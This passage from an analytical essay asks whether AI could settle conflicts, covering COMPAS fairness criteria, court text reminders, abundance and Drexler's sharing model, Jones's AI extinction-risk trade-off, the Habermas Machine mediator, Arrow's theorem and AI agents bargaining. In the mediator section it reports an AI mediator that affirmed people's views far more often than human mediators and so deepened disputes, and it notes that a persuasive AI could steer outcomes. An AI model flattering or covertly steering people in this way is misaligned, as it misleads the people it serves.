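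Elzayn and Goldin found that, on the COMPAS data, standard methods for making a score fairer mostly swapped one kind of unfairness for another, and tended to increase total unfairness when they reduced accuracy. They also found an exception to the impossibility, which is that an imperfect score can sometimes be fair in both senses, even when the groups differ, if the outcome is a quantity rather than a yes or no.

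Given two defendants at random, COMPAS ranked their risks correctly about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Advanced AI could presumably do better, but a new arrest also depends on things that happen after the score, such as losing a job or meeting a police patrol. Advanced AI is therefore unlikely to resolve the conflict between the fairness rules by predicting perfectly.

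### Whether the criteria measure fairness

The proof matters only if each criterion is worth meeting, and equal false positive rates may not be. Suppose that a score gives everyone's true risk, which is either 20 or 70 per cent, and that a court flags the people at 70. Half of one group and a tenth of the other are at 70 per cent. The false positive rates are then 27 and 4 per cent, even though the court treats people with the same risk alike. On this view, the gap reflects the mix of risks in each group and does not show that a calibrated score is unfair.

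ProPublica's side can answer that the gap has real consequences. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk label brings a longer sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate serve extra time on average, equal to the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences. With the Broward County gap and a difference of one year, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who were not going to reoffend. Whether that is unfair when the court could not have known which defendants would reoffend is a moral question. The fairness criteria do not settle it, because they do not specify whose errors matter or how much harm each error does.

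Smola and Smola prove that whenever the data for two groups differ, a score can pass any finite list of fairness tests of a broad mathematical type and still fail another test of the same type, even when the base rates are equal. They also show that approximate fairness is possible, and work out the best achievable trade-offs between it and predictive power.

Courts want to predict crimes, but the records show arrests. Police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, according to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova. If police catch one group's offenders more often, the recorded base rates may differ even when the true rates are the same. Suppose that 60 per cent of both groups reoffended, and that police arrested 85 per cent of the Black reoffenders and 65 per cent of the white ones. The records would then show base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, as in Broward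 County. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened there, but the example shows a weakness in the perfect-prediction exception. A machine that predicted every arrest correctly would meet all three of Kleinberg's conditions while reproducing any bias in who gets arrested.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had also made an error in processing its arrest data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error changes the positive predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

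### Changing the base rates

Even accurate base rates can change because they depend partly on what governments do. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to obey a rule based partly on the consequences of disobeying. An authority first adjusts its classifier, partly by adding random errors, until the error rates are equal across groups. It then changes the penalties or rewards until both groups comply at the same rate. Because the base rates are now equal, the label also means the same for both groups, and the fairness rules no longer conflict.

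But the same label may now bring a heavier penalty in one group than in the other. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income. Many people accept those, but a fine that varied by race would be much harder to defend. Penn and Patty show that the penalties can also be equal in a broad set of circumstances, so the new conflict is sometimes avoidable.

A cheaper approach is to help defendants get to court. Judges deciding whether to release a defendant worry about missed court dates as well as new crimes, and COMPAS produces a separate score for the risk of missing court. A judge can issue an arrest warrant for someone who misses a date, and that person may then go to jail. The policy researcher Sharad Goel writes in HKS Magazine that people rarely miss court to escape justice, and more often have no childcare or transport, or are confused about when and where to appear.

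Goel and his colleagues tested a simple remedy with the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025, *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*). They randomly assigned 2,898 of 5,709 clients to receive text messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date. The other 2,811 received none. Judges issued warrants at the first court date for 12.1 per cent of clients without reminders and 9.7 per cent of those with them, a fall of about a fifth. Over the whole experiment, 6.6 per cent of clients without reminders went to jail because of a missed date, compared with 5.2 per cent of those with them.

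The messages cost about 60 cents per case. Keeping one person out of jail took reminders to about 70 people and cost about $43. The true effect on jailing could be much smaller, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. Earlier trials of text reminders had mixed results. Two found clear reductions in missed court dates, two found reductions that could have been due to chance, and one found slightly more warrants among people who got the messages.

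The impossibility proof still holds after the experiment. If reminders cut missed dates from 20 to 16 per cent in one group and from 10 to 8 per cent in another, the base rates still differ, and any imperfect score for the remaining risk still breaks one of the three conditions. But the proof takes the base rates as given and concerns only the score, so it does not show that a court must choose between jailing people who would have turned up and releasing people who will miss their dates. A text message helps with both problems, and it is close to a Pareto improvement, since only the taxpayers who pay the 60 cents lose anything.

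The reminders are more like the clinic's better timetable than the new vaccine, because courts could have sent text messages years earlier. They lacked good evidence that the messages would keep people out of jail. That evidence came from a randomised trial, and a more accurate risk score would not have provided it. Scores can even hide such an opportunity. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that many existing tools were trained on data from defendants who got no reminders, so they may overstate the risk for people who do.

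Reminders do not provide childcare or a ride to court, and the researchers expect them to have only a small effect on the total number of people in jail, because stays for missed court dates are usually short. Reminders also do not address the risk that a defendant will commit a new crime, which is the risk at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. Reducing that risk would probably take slower and more expensive help, and in the meantime judges who use a score still have to decide which of its errors to equalise.

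## A thousandfold increase in resources: whether abundance ends conflict over shares

The fairness rules for risk scores conflict no matter how rich a county becomes. Many other conflicts are over things people could have more of, such as land, money or clean water, and some writers expect advanced AI to end those conflicts by making these things abundant.

### Whether every shortage is a shortage of intelligence

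In *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems*, the writer Tomas Pueyo argues that most misery comes from scarcity and that enough intelligence would end nearly all of it. He traces goods back to what people need to make them. Food takes land, fertiliser, machinery and transport. Fertiliser takes mined phosphorus and potassium, and nitrogen that factories use a lot of energy to extract from the air. Pueyo does the same for trucks, water and housing, and ends with four scarce things: land, raw materials, energy and human work. He says people have used intelligence to make the first three less scarce, and that human work is just intelligence now that machines do the physical labour, so he concludes that intelligence is the only fundamental shortage.

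Energy is Pueyo's strongest case. In 1800 people had to work five hours to buy an hour of lighting. Today they work less than a second for it, a more than 18,000-fold drop. He expects solar power or fusion to make energy so cheap that people barely notice the bill. But cheap energy still produces heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If fusion plants supplied a thousand times what people use today, the waste heat would equal a sixth of that sunlight and warm the planet by roughly 10°C. People would have to use energy on that scale away from Earth, or get most of their growth from things that need little energy, such as better medicines.

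Aluminium was once so scarce that royalty used it in place of silver. The metal had always been in the ground, and it became common once people learned to extract it easily. Gold and neodymium are harder cases because the Earth has a limited amount of each. Pueyo proposes transmutation, which turns one element into another through nuclear reactions, but he admits that this takes too much energy today. Substitutes will probably come sooner. For example, many electric motors use neodymium magnets, but engineers can build motors with electromagnets instead.

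Technology can also replace land as a place to grow food. The heavy plough and the horse collar helped farmers settle northern Europe about a thousand years ago, and Pueyo expects indoor farms to need hardly any land. Land as a location is harder to replace. He notes that people pay to live near friends, family and other people they value, and a second Earth would add no homes within walking distance of them.

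The step from human work to intelligence is the weakest. Intelligence helped to reduce all of these shortages, but cheap light also required mines, power stations and cables, and AI systems would need physical equipment too. Some shortages are also deliberate. Pueyo calls building regulations an "artificial form of scarcity", and new discoveries would not remove rules that existing homeowners want to keep.

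Pueyo also expects most wars to end, because he thinks scarcity causes most of them. One of his readers replied that people have more often fought for glory, religion or ideas, and that the war in Ukraine is not about scarcity. Even rivals who fight over resources may care more about who gets them than about how much there is.

### Sharing a much larger total

Pueyo's argument depends on scarcity disappearing, but conflict over resources might ease long before that. In a London talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018), an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed that a very large expansion of resources would make a fair division attractive even to selfish rivals. The result would be close to a Pareto improvement. Drexler set out the model more fully in a later essay of the same name.

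The model uses logarithmic utility, so every doubling of resources is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Drexler argues mainly with diagrams, but a short calculation shows how the idea works.

Suppose that two rivals, A and B, each hold half of everything, and that the total is about to grow to R times its present size. If they share it equally, each gains ln R. If A grabs 90 per cent, A gets 1.8 times as much as an equal split would give, which adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59, however large R is. Suppose also that a failed grab costs A all of the growth and leaves A with the original half. If the chance of failure is p, grabbing pays when

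(1 − p) × (ln R + ln 1.8) > ln R

which is true when p is less than ln 1.8/(ln R + ln 1.8).

| Size of the new total | A's gain from an equal split | A's gain from 90% | Grabbing pays if the risk of failure is below | B's resources if A succeeds, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.59 | 100% | One fifth |
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% | Three tenths |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% | Twice as much |
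| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% | 200 times as much |

The advantage of taking 90 per cent is 0.59 in every row, but the amount A stands to lose by trying changes. In this example, A loses nothing from a failed grab if the total is fixed, but if the total grows a thousandfold, A misses out on a share 500 times as large as everything the two rivals now own together.

Whether A would be deterred depends on the actual risk of failure, which the model does not include. A country or company with a long lead in advanced AI might estimate its own risk at below 8 per cent. B might also resist less, since it would be 200 times richer than before even if it lost the contest. If resources grew by only half, losing would take away 70 per cent of what B had, so B would have good reason to fight.

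Drexler points out that logarithmic utility ignores context. Most people on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling it than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. This helps his argument, because to rivals with today's resources, the larger share looks even less important than the formula implies. But this requires the rivals to treat the whole expansion as one decision. At 3.5 per cent a year, which he gives as typical world growth, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, or ten doublings. If the rivals looked only one doubling ahead, trying to grab the larger share would be worthwhile at failure risks of up to 46 per cent each time.

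Security is a more serious difficulty. If A's 90 per cent buys enough weapons to take B's 10 per cent, B cannot safely enjoy that share, and either rival may seize resources out of fear. Drexler replies that purely defensive systems are technically possible and could protect the poorer party. However, he leaves the details to further work and accepts that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic". Such power is the kind of good Berlin had in mind when he wrote about wolves and lambs, and two people cannot both have it over each other, however rich they become.

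### Goods that stay scarce

The economist Fred Hirsch wrote in the 1970s about positional goods, whose value depends on how much one person has compared with others. Only one family can own the highest house on the hill, and only a tenth of people can be in the richest tenth. If every income rises a thousandfold, bids for the house rise too, and the other bidders still lose. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

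Abundance can still make it less bad to have the smallest share. Drexler describes a future in which the billionaires stay on top and build starships while the poorest people have "only" orbital spacecraft. The poorest would still rank last, but they would not be hungry. How bad their position would be depends on how much of the misery of poverty comes from lacking things and how much from ranking low, which nobody has been able to observe at a thousand times today's wealth. People can also find more things to compete at, so someone who ranks low in wealth may be the best gardener on their street.

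New kinds of abundance may create new shortages. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, starts from Herbert Simon's observation that a wealth of information "creates a poverty of attention". Kirgis predicts that fewer people will become experts when AI can answer any question, and that fewer will work together when it can carry out any project. These are conjectures, and a shortage of collaborators is a milder problem than a shortage of food. But attention will stay limited however rich a society becomes. A popular singer, for example, will still have only 24 hours a day for all the people who want to meet her.

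### Values that diverge as options grow

People with very different moral views mostly agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that this agreement may not survive abundance. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so people who disagree about what makes a life go well can all want more of it. Once everyone has enough, they will start spending on what they value for its own sake. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might then aim for a life of undifferentiated bliss, which might hardly seem like a life to someone who values achieving their aims.

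Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Advanced technology would let people's views move further apart, because people could alter their own minds and choose AI advisers with different outlooks.

Better reasoning would settle some of these disagreements, since many rest on mistakes about facts or logic. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it would settle most, because people start from different intuitions and differ over which arguments should persuade them. Many would also ignore advice they disliked, much as politicians today choose advisers who already share their views.

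This divergence weakens the claim about AI less than it first appears to. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's own example, two rival moral views produce lists of improvements that both start with easily curable diseases and then extreme poverty. The lists diverge only further down, possibly at a point "very far from the world today". Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity will reach something close to the best possible future, and MacAskill estimates that humanity, if it survives, can expect to achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of that future's value. A future could fall that far short and still contain very little hunger or disease.

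Greater wealth might also make people more generous, because they run out of things to buy for themselves. The evidence so far is discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Some selfish wants, such as living longer or owning more galaxies, also have no natural limit.

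Limitless wants would undermine Drexler's model, which assumes that each extra unit of resources is worth less than the last. If A wanted to build as many temples as possible and valued the millionth as much as the first, trying to seize 90 per cent of a thousandfold total would be worthwhile at failure risks of up to 44 per cent, compared with 8 per cent under logarithmic utility. The rivals most likely to fight over an enormous surplus may therefore be those devoted to a cause, because people who want only comfort would soon have enough.

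People with different values can still trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so he agrees to recycle if she stops littering, and both think the world has improved. Similarly, a majority with ordinary tastes might keep our galaxy while a minority who want as many happy lives as possible take the distant ones, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Advanced AI could help find such deals and enforce the contracts, if AI agents prove good at bargaining.

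Trade works less well between groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two religions that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other. Threats are a greater danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people carried out even a small share of such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good that abundance made possible. A small group with most of the power, or a majority that bans whatever it does not value, could also prevent good trades.

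### The risk of getting there

Drexler's rivals give up nothing to receive their thousandfold increase in resources. If the same technology might also kill everyone, people first have to decide how much risk the increase is worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) considers how long people should run an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity.

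If each extra year of using advanced AI brings 10 per cent more consumption and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, the gain outweighs the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of extra money, and they should stop using the AI once it reaches ten.

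Under logarithmic utility, the ratio rises with the logarithm of consumption. For the ratio to go from six to ten, ln c has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10 per cent a year, and the chance of extinction over those years is one in three. Jones finds this willingness to gamble remarkable.

He also tries utility functions with greater curvature, γ (gamma), in which extra consumption loses its value faster. Under logarithmic utility, where γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next dollar. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, and utility has a ceiling that even infinite wealth cannot exceed. With this curve, the ratio reaches ten after consumption grows by only 57 per cent, so people should run the AI for four and a half years and accept a total risk of 4 per cent.

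More curvature also makes sharing easier. With γ at 2, rival A would grab 90 per cent of a thousandfold total only if the risk of failure were below about 1 in 2,000. If extra wealth quickly loses its value, people have little reason to fight over shares of it or to risk their lives to get it. An optimist who relies on Drexler's argument therefore has a weaker case for hurrying.

Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and small changes to them greatly affect the result. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the threshold falls from ten to five, which is below today's ratio of six, so Americans with average incomes should not run the AI at all. Poorer people might disagree, since with γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a ratio of only 2.5 and would want to go ahead. The choice of how much risk to run is therefore also a conflict between rich and poor, because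 the same decision applies to both.

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people first use the AI. He calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in return for different benefits.

| Curvature of utility | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
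| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With more curved utility, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, but longer lives justify a large one. Jones says longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so the gain from longer lives does not shrink as people get richer. He assumes that society discounts the future by 1 per cent a year after allowing for births, and that a 1 per cent death rate adds another 1 per cent. Halving the death rate cuts the total from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth a third more. That gain justifies a 25 per cent risk of losing everything, and faster growth accounts for the rest of each figure in the last column.

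In this model, cures for disease therefore justify much more risk than greater wealth does. But the model treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people find extinction worse, and they would accept less risk. If society discounts the future much less, the model's acceptable risk in return for longer lives and infinite consumption rises above 90 per cent, which few people would accept.

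Both models also take the risk as given. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems. In an interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he described the trade-off as accepting 9 per cent growth instead of 10 per cent to "buy insurance against all of these risks". At 9 per cent growth, a 55-fold increase in consumption would take about 44 years instead of 40. If the slower path also halved Jones's yearly risk to 0.5 per cent, the chance of extinction along the way would fall from 33 to 20 per cent.

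A delay most harms the people who die before the cures arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for a slower pace while recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anthropic made such a trade-off in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to improve security and the model's alignment with human intentions.

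People disagree about how much a given delay would improve safety. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement, because the United States is not far enough ahead of China to slow down for that long alone. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled Amodei's proposal that companies wait at least 60 days before using each new model for their own AI research. They found that it would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model while they waited.

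Any such delay runs into the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis sees in the race between AI companies. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together.

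## An AI mediator: whether machines can settle disagreement over goals

Deciding how fast to build advanced AI is a good example of what the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called a "wicked problem" in 1973. They meant a problem whose parties disagree even about what it is, so nobody can say when it is solved. Planners of the time hoped for a system that would search for goals, forecast events, compare strategies and correct its own errors. Rittel and Webber thought such a system was unattainable and doubted that it was desirable.

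Levine (2026) writes in *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?* that many people now imagine AI works, or will work, much like that system. Levine, who studies citizenship at Tufts University, gives three reasons why problems are wicked. Rittel and Webber's ten features fall roughly under these reasons as follows.

| Reason | Features of wicked problems |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Each problem is unique and a symptom of another problem. There is no full list of solutions and no way to test the one chosen. |
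| Moral choice | The problem has no definitive statement and no point at which the work is done. Answers are good or bad, not true or false, and people can choose the explanation that suits their proposal. |
| Legitimacy | Experiments are impossible or unethical, and planners have no right to be wrong, because other people bear the results. |

AI could plausibly help with missing knowledge. A school system is hard to study because it has so many features and links to the rest of society, and Levine asks whether a large language model could cope with that complexity. To handle such complexity, Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) proposes using AI to turn what people say in policy meetings into data for computer simulations, then bringing the results to the next meeting. People planning a move to green energy could then see earlier how a local decision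 affects jobs or land elsewhere. The proposal is still an untested hypothesis.

Moral choice and legitimacy are harder. When Levine asked ChatGPT whether AI could resolve wicked problems, it answered that AI cannot choose values "in a legitimate way". Levine gives this answer little weight because developers decide what their models decline to do. He compares AI to a market or a body of law, which also uses rules to turn many people's conflicting wishes into a result. On this view, a machine can certainly give an answer, but it matters whether people have good reason to accept it.

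### The Habermas Machine

The first large test of AI as a mediator came from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The Habermas Machine works with groups of about five people, who never talk to each other directly:

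1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The system repeats this to produce several statements.
4. The participants rank these statements and write criticisms of the one that comes top.
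5. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms, and the participants rank those too.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The experiments involved 5,734 people in total, all in the United Kingdom and most recruited through an online platform.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and trained one member of each to write group statements, with a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), and people tended to favour longer statements, but the machine's still had stronger endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length. Independent raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including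 the minority's view. None of the human mediators was a professional, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat one.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not change among 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. It rose similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from mediation itself rather than the machine.

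A mediator could produce agreement by ignoring the minority. To check for this, the researchers converted each text into numbers that show where it lies between the two sides. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. The majority still grew more often than the minority.

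Finally, the team held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
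| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three positions, and opinion on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert witnesses, and nothing depended on its conclusions. Someone who endorses a group statement may also be agreeing to very little. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay from the same research, notes that common ground can be a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. Such a statement is useful before a vote or a negotiation, but it does not resolve the disagreement.

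### Critics and later experiments

Some political theorists think the machine has the wrong aim. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it overvalues agreement, keeps people apart and reduces their role to producing and rating opinions. He also points out that a language model wrote most of the questions and that the designers removed any likely to provoke offensive comments, so the most bitter disputes may never have reached the machine. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), another critic, Volpe, objects that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that a group statement can report a range of views, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

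No independent team appears to have repeated the main experiments, but researchers have since tested other AI mediators, with mixed results. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), a buyer and a seller tried to settle a dispute with either an AI or a human mediator. The AI suggested trade-offs more often, such as one side giving way on an issue it cared less about. When the dispute left a lot of room for both sides to gain, sellers did better with the AI. Such disputes are below the frontier, so the mediator's job is to find a deal that is better for both sides.

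AI can also make a dispute worse by being too agreeable. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI that talked to people separately before they met the other side. About 37 per cent of its messages affirmed what the person had said, compared with 19 per cent for human mediators. People who had talked to a human rated the disputed issues as less important than before, while people who had talked to the AI rated them as slightly more important. The researchers then rewrote the AI's instructions so that it challenged people more.

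### What Arrow's theorem rules out

If people still disagree after a mediator has done its best, they need a rule for turning their separate preferences into one decision. Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that every such rule has a flaw.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Homes | Park | School |
| Ben | Park | School | Homes |
| Cleo | School | Homes | Park |

Ana and Cleo prefer homes to a park. Ana and Ben prefer a park to a school. Ben and Cleo prefer a school to homes. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result. If the council votes first between homes and the park, and then between the winner and the school, the school wins. If it starts with the park and the school, homes win.

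Arrow asked whether a better rule could avoid such trouble. He set four conditions:

- The rule produces a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

He proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more options. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which does not meet the third. In the example, the method produces a three-way tie. If all three members moved the school to the bottom of their lists, homes would win, even though nobody had changed their mind about whether homes or the park was better.

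The theorem doesn't show that every group will face a cycle, or that all decisions are equally bad. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all prefer each of the three buildings to an empty site, building any of them is a Pareto improvement.

One way around the theorem is to ask how strongly people feel, since Arrow's rules use only the order of their preferences. For example, the three members might score each option out of ten.

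| | Homes | Park | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Cleo | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 13 |

The park now wins clearly. But Cleo, who likes the park least, can raise her score for homes from 4 to 9, and homes then win by 19 to 18. An AI that knew Cleo well might spot the exaggeration, but it would still have to assume that her 10 means as much as Ben's 10, which is hard to defend if people's values have no common scale. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* gives both difficulties as reasons for using rankings, although an earlier version of the machine used scores. People can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings too.

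The theorem can also be avoided when people's preferences follow a pattern. If the council were choosing between a low, a medium and a tall building, each member might have a favourite height and like the others less the further they are from it. Nobody would then put the medium building last. With an odd number of voters, majority voting on such preferences never cycles, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. The cycle over the empty site was possible only because each option was somebody's last choice. A mediator might help by getting people to agree on what the choice is mainly about, even if they disagree on the answer.

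A mediator can also change what people want, which Arrow's theorem takes as fixed. If Ben learns that a school would bring heavy traffic past his house, he may move homes into second place. Homes then beat both the park and the school, which ends the cycle. The mediator may also find a new option that all three members like better, such as a school with flats above it.

However, an AI that was good at persuasion could have produced any of the three results by talking to the right person. If Ana, rather than Ben, had swapped her second and third choices, the school would have won, and if Cleo had done so, the park would have. Tessler and colleagues checked for this danger in the citizens' assembly and found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts in opinion. The danger might be greater with a mediator whose owner cared about the result.

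### Bargaining by AI agents

People who disagree can sometimes make a deal instead of agreeing on a single answer. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour would find a deal that suited both if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them is expensive. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, proposes that AI agents could do this work for almost nothing. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

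In one of Krier's examples, a parent whose child has asthma has an agent that asks a high price for letting any diesel lorry use their street. The lorry's agent compares this price with the cost of a detour and either pays or goes another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the other agents drop their prices to clear the road. Today a council can ban lorries, limit their hours or charge them a fee, but such general rules take little account of how much a particular trip matters or a particular resident minds. With such agents, thousands of poor residents could also bargain as a group with a factory, which they can rarely afford to do now. Obadia (2026) sets out a similar vision in a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA.

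Krier accepts that bargaining cannot decide who starts with which rights. If residents have a right to clean air, lorry drivers must pay them, but if drivers have a right to use the road, the residents must pay them to stay away. They may reach a deal either way, but different people end up richer. A poor farmer may also sell a right cheaply because he needs cash, so the result partly reflects who already had money. Krier leaves the starting rights to law and democratic politics, and expects the state to enforce contracts and forbid acts too dangerous to price, such as making a pathogen. One reader of the essay added that some friction is useful. For example, a job application that takes effort shows real interest, but AI has made it trivial to send hundreds.

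### Why some good deals still fail

Even when bargaining takes no time or money, each side has a reason to hide what it would accept, and this can prevent worthwhile deals. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to themselves, and neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can then guarantee every worthwhile deal without outside money.

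In Krier's example, suppose that using the street is worth anything from 0 to 100 pence to the lorry's owner and costs the resident anything from 0 to 100 pence in discomfort, with every amount equally likely. Both agents name a price at the same moment. If the owner's offer is at least as high as the resident's demand, they trade at the midpoint. An honest owner would often pay more than necessary, so the owner's agent offers less than the trip is worth, and the resident's agent asks for more than the discomfort costs. In the best-known equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, they use these formulas:

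Offer = 2/3 × value + 8⅓ pence

Demand = 2/3 × cost + 25 pence

If the trip is worth 60 pence and the discomfort costs 50, the owner offers about 48 pence and the resident demands about 58. They make no deal, although one at 55 pence would have left both better off. With these formulas, the two sides trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25 pence.

If d is the value minus the cost in pounds, its probability density is 1 − d when d is positive. If every worthwhile deal happened, the average gain per encounter would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or about 16.7 pence. Without the deals worth less than 25 pence, the integral starts at 1/4 and the average gain is 9/64, or about 14.1 pence. The two sides therefore get about 84 per cent of the possible gain, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better on average in this case.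 About 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

More intelligent agents would not remove this loss, because it comes from the incentive to hide information, not from slow or careless bargaining. Krier wants each agent to be a loyal advocate, and a loyal advocate will not reveal that its client would accept less. The loss would disappear if both agents could prove what their clients wanted, but each client would often prefer not to have the proof. An outsider could also pay both sides to be honest, but in this example the payments would have to average 1/6, as much as all the deals are worth. Competition is a more practical remedy. If the lorry can use any of many similar streets, no resident can profitably ask for much more than the true cost.

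An optimist would welcome the 84 per cent figure. In this example, banning lorries gains nothing, and free access gains nothing on average because the average trip is worth only as much as the discomfort it causes. However, a flat charge of 50 pence would already achieve 75 per cent of the possible gain, so AI agents would help most where no such charge exists.

The difficulty grows when many people must agree to one deal. Krier imagines a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and must pay every homeowner nearby. To stop anyone from holding out for an excessive payment, the homeowners' agents privately enter the lowest payment each would accept, and the software turns these figures into a single offer at a common price. Krier argues that nobody gains by overstating their figure, since a high one may prevent the deal and does not raise that person's own payment. But if everyone must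 agree, the common price has to satisfy the homeowner with the highest figure, who does gain by overstating it.

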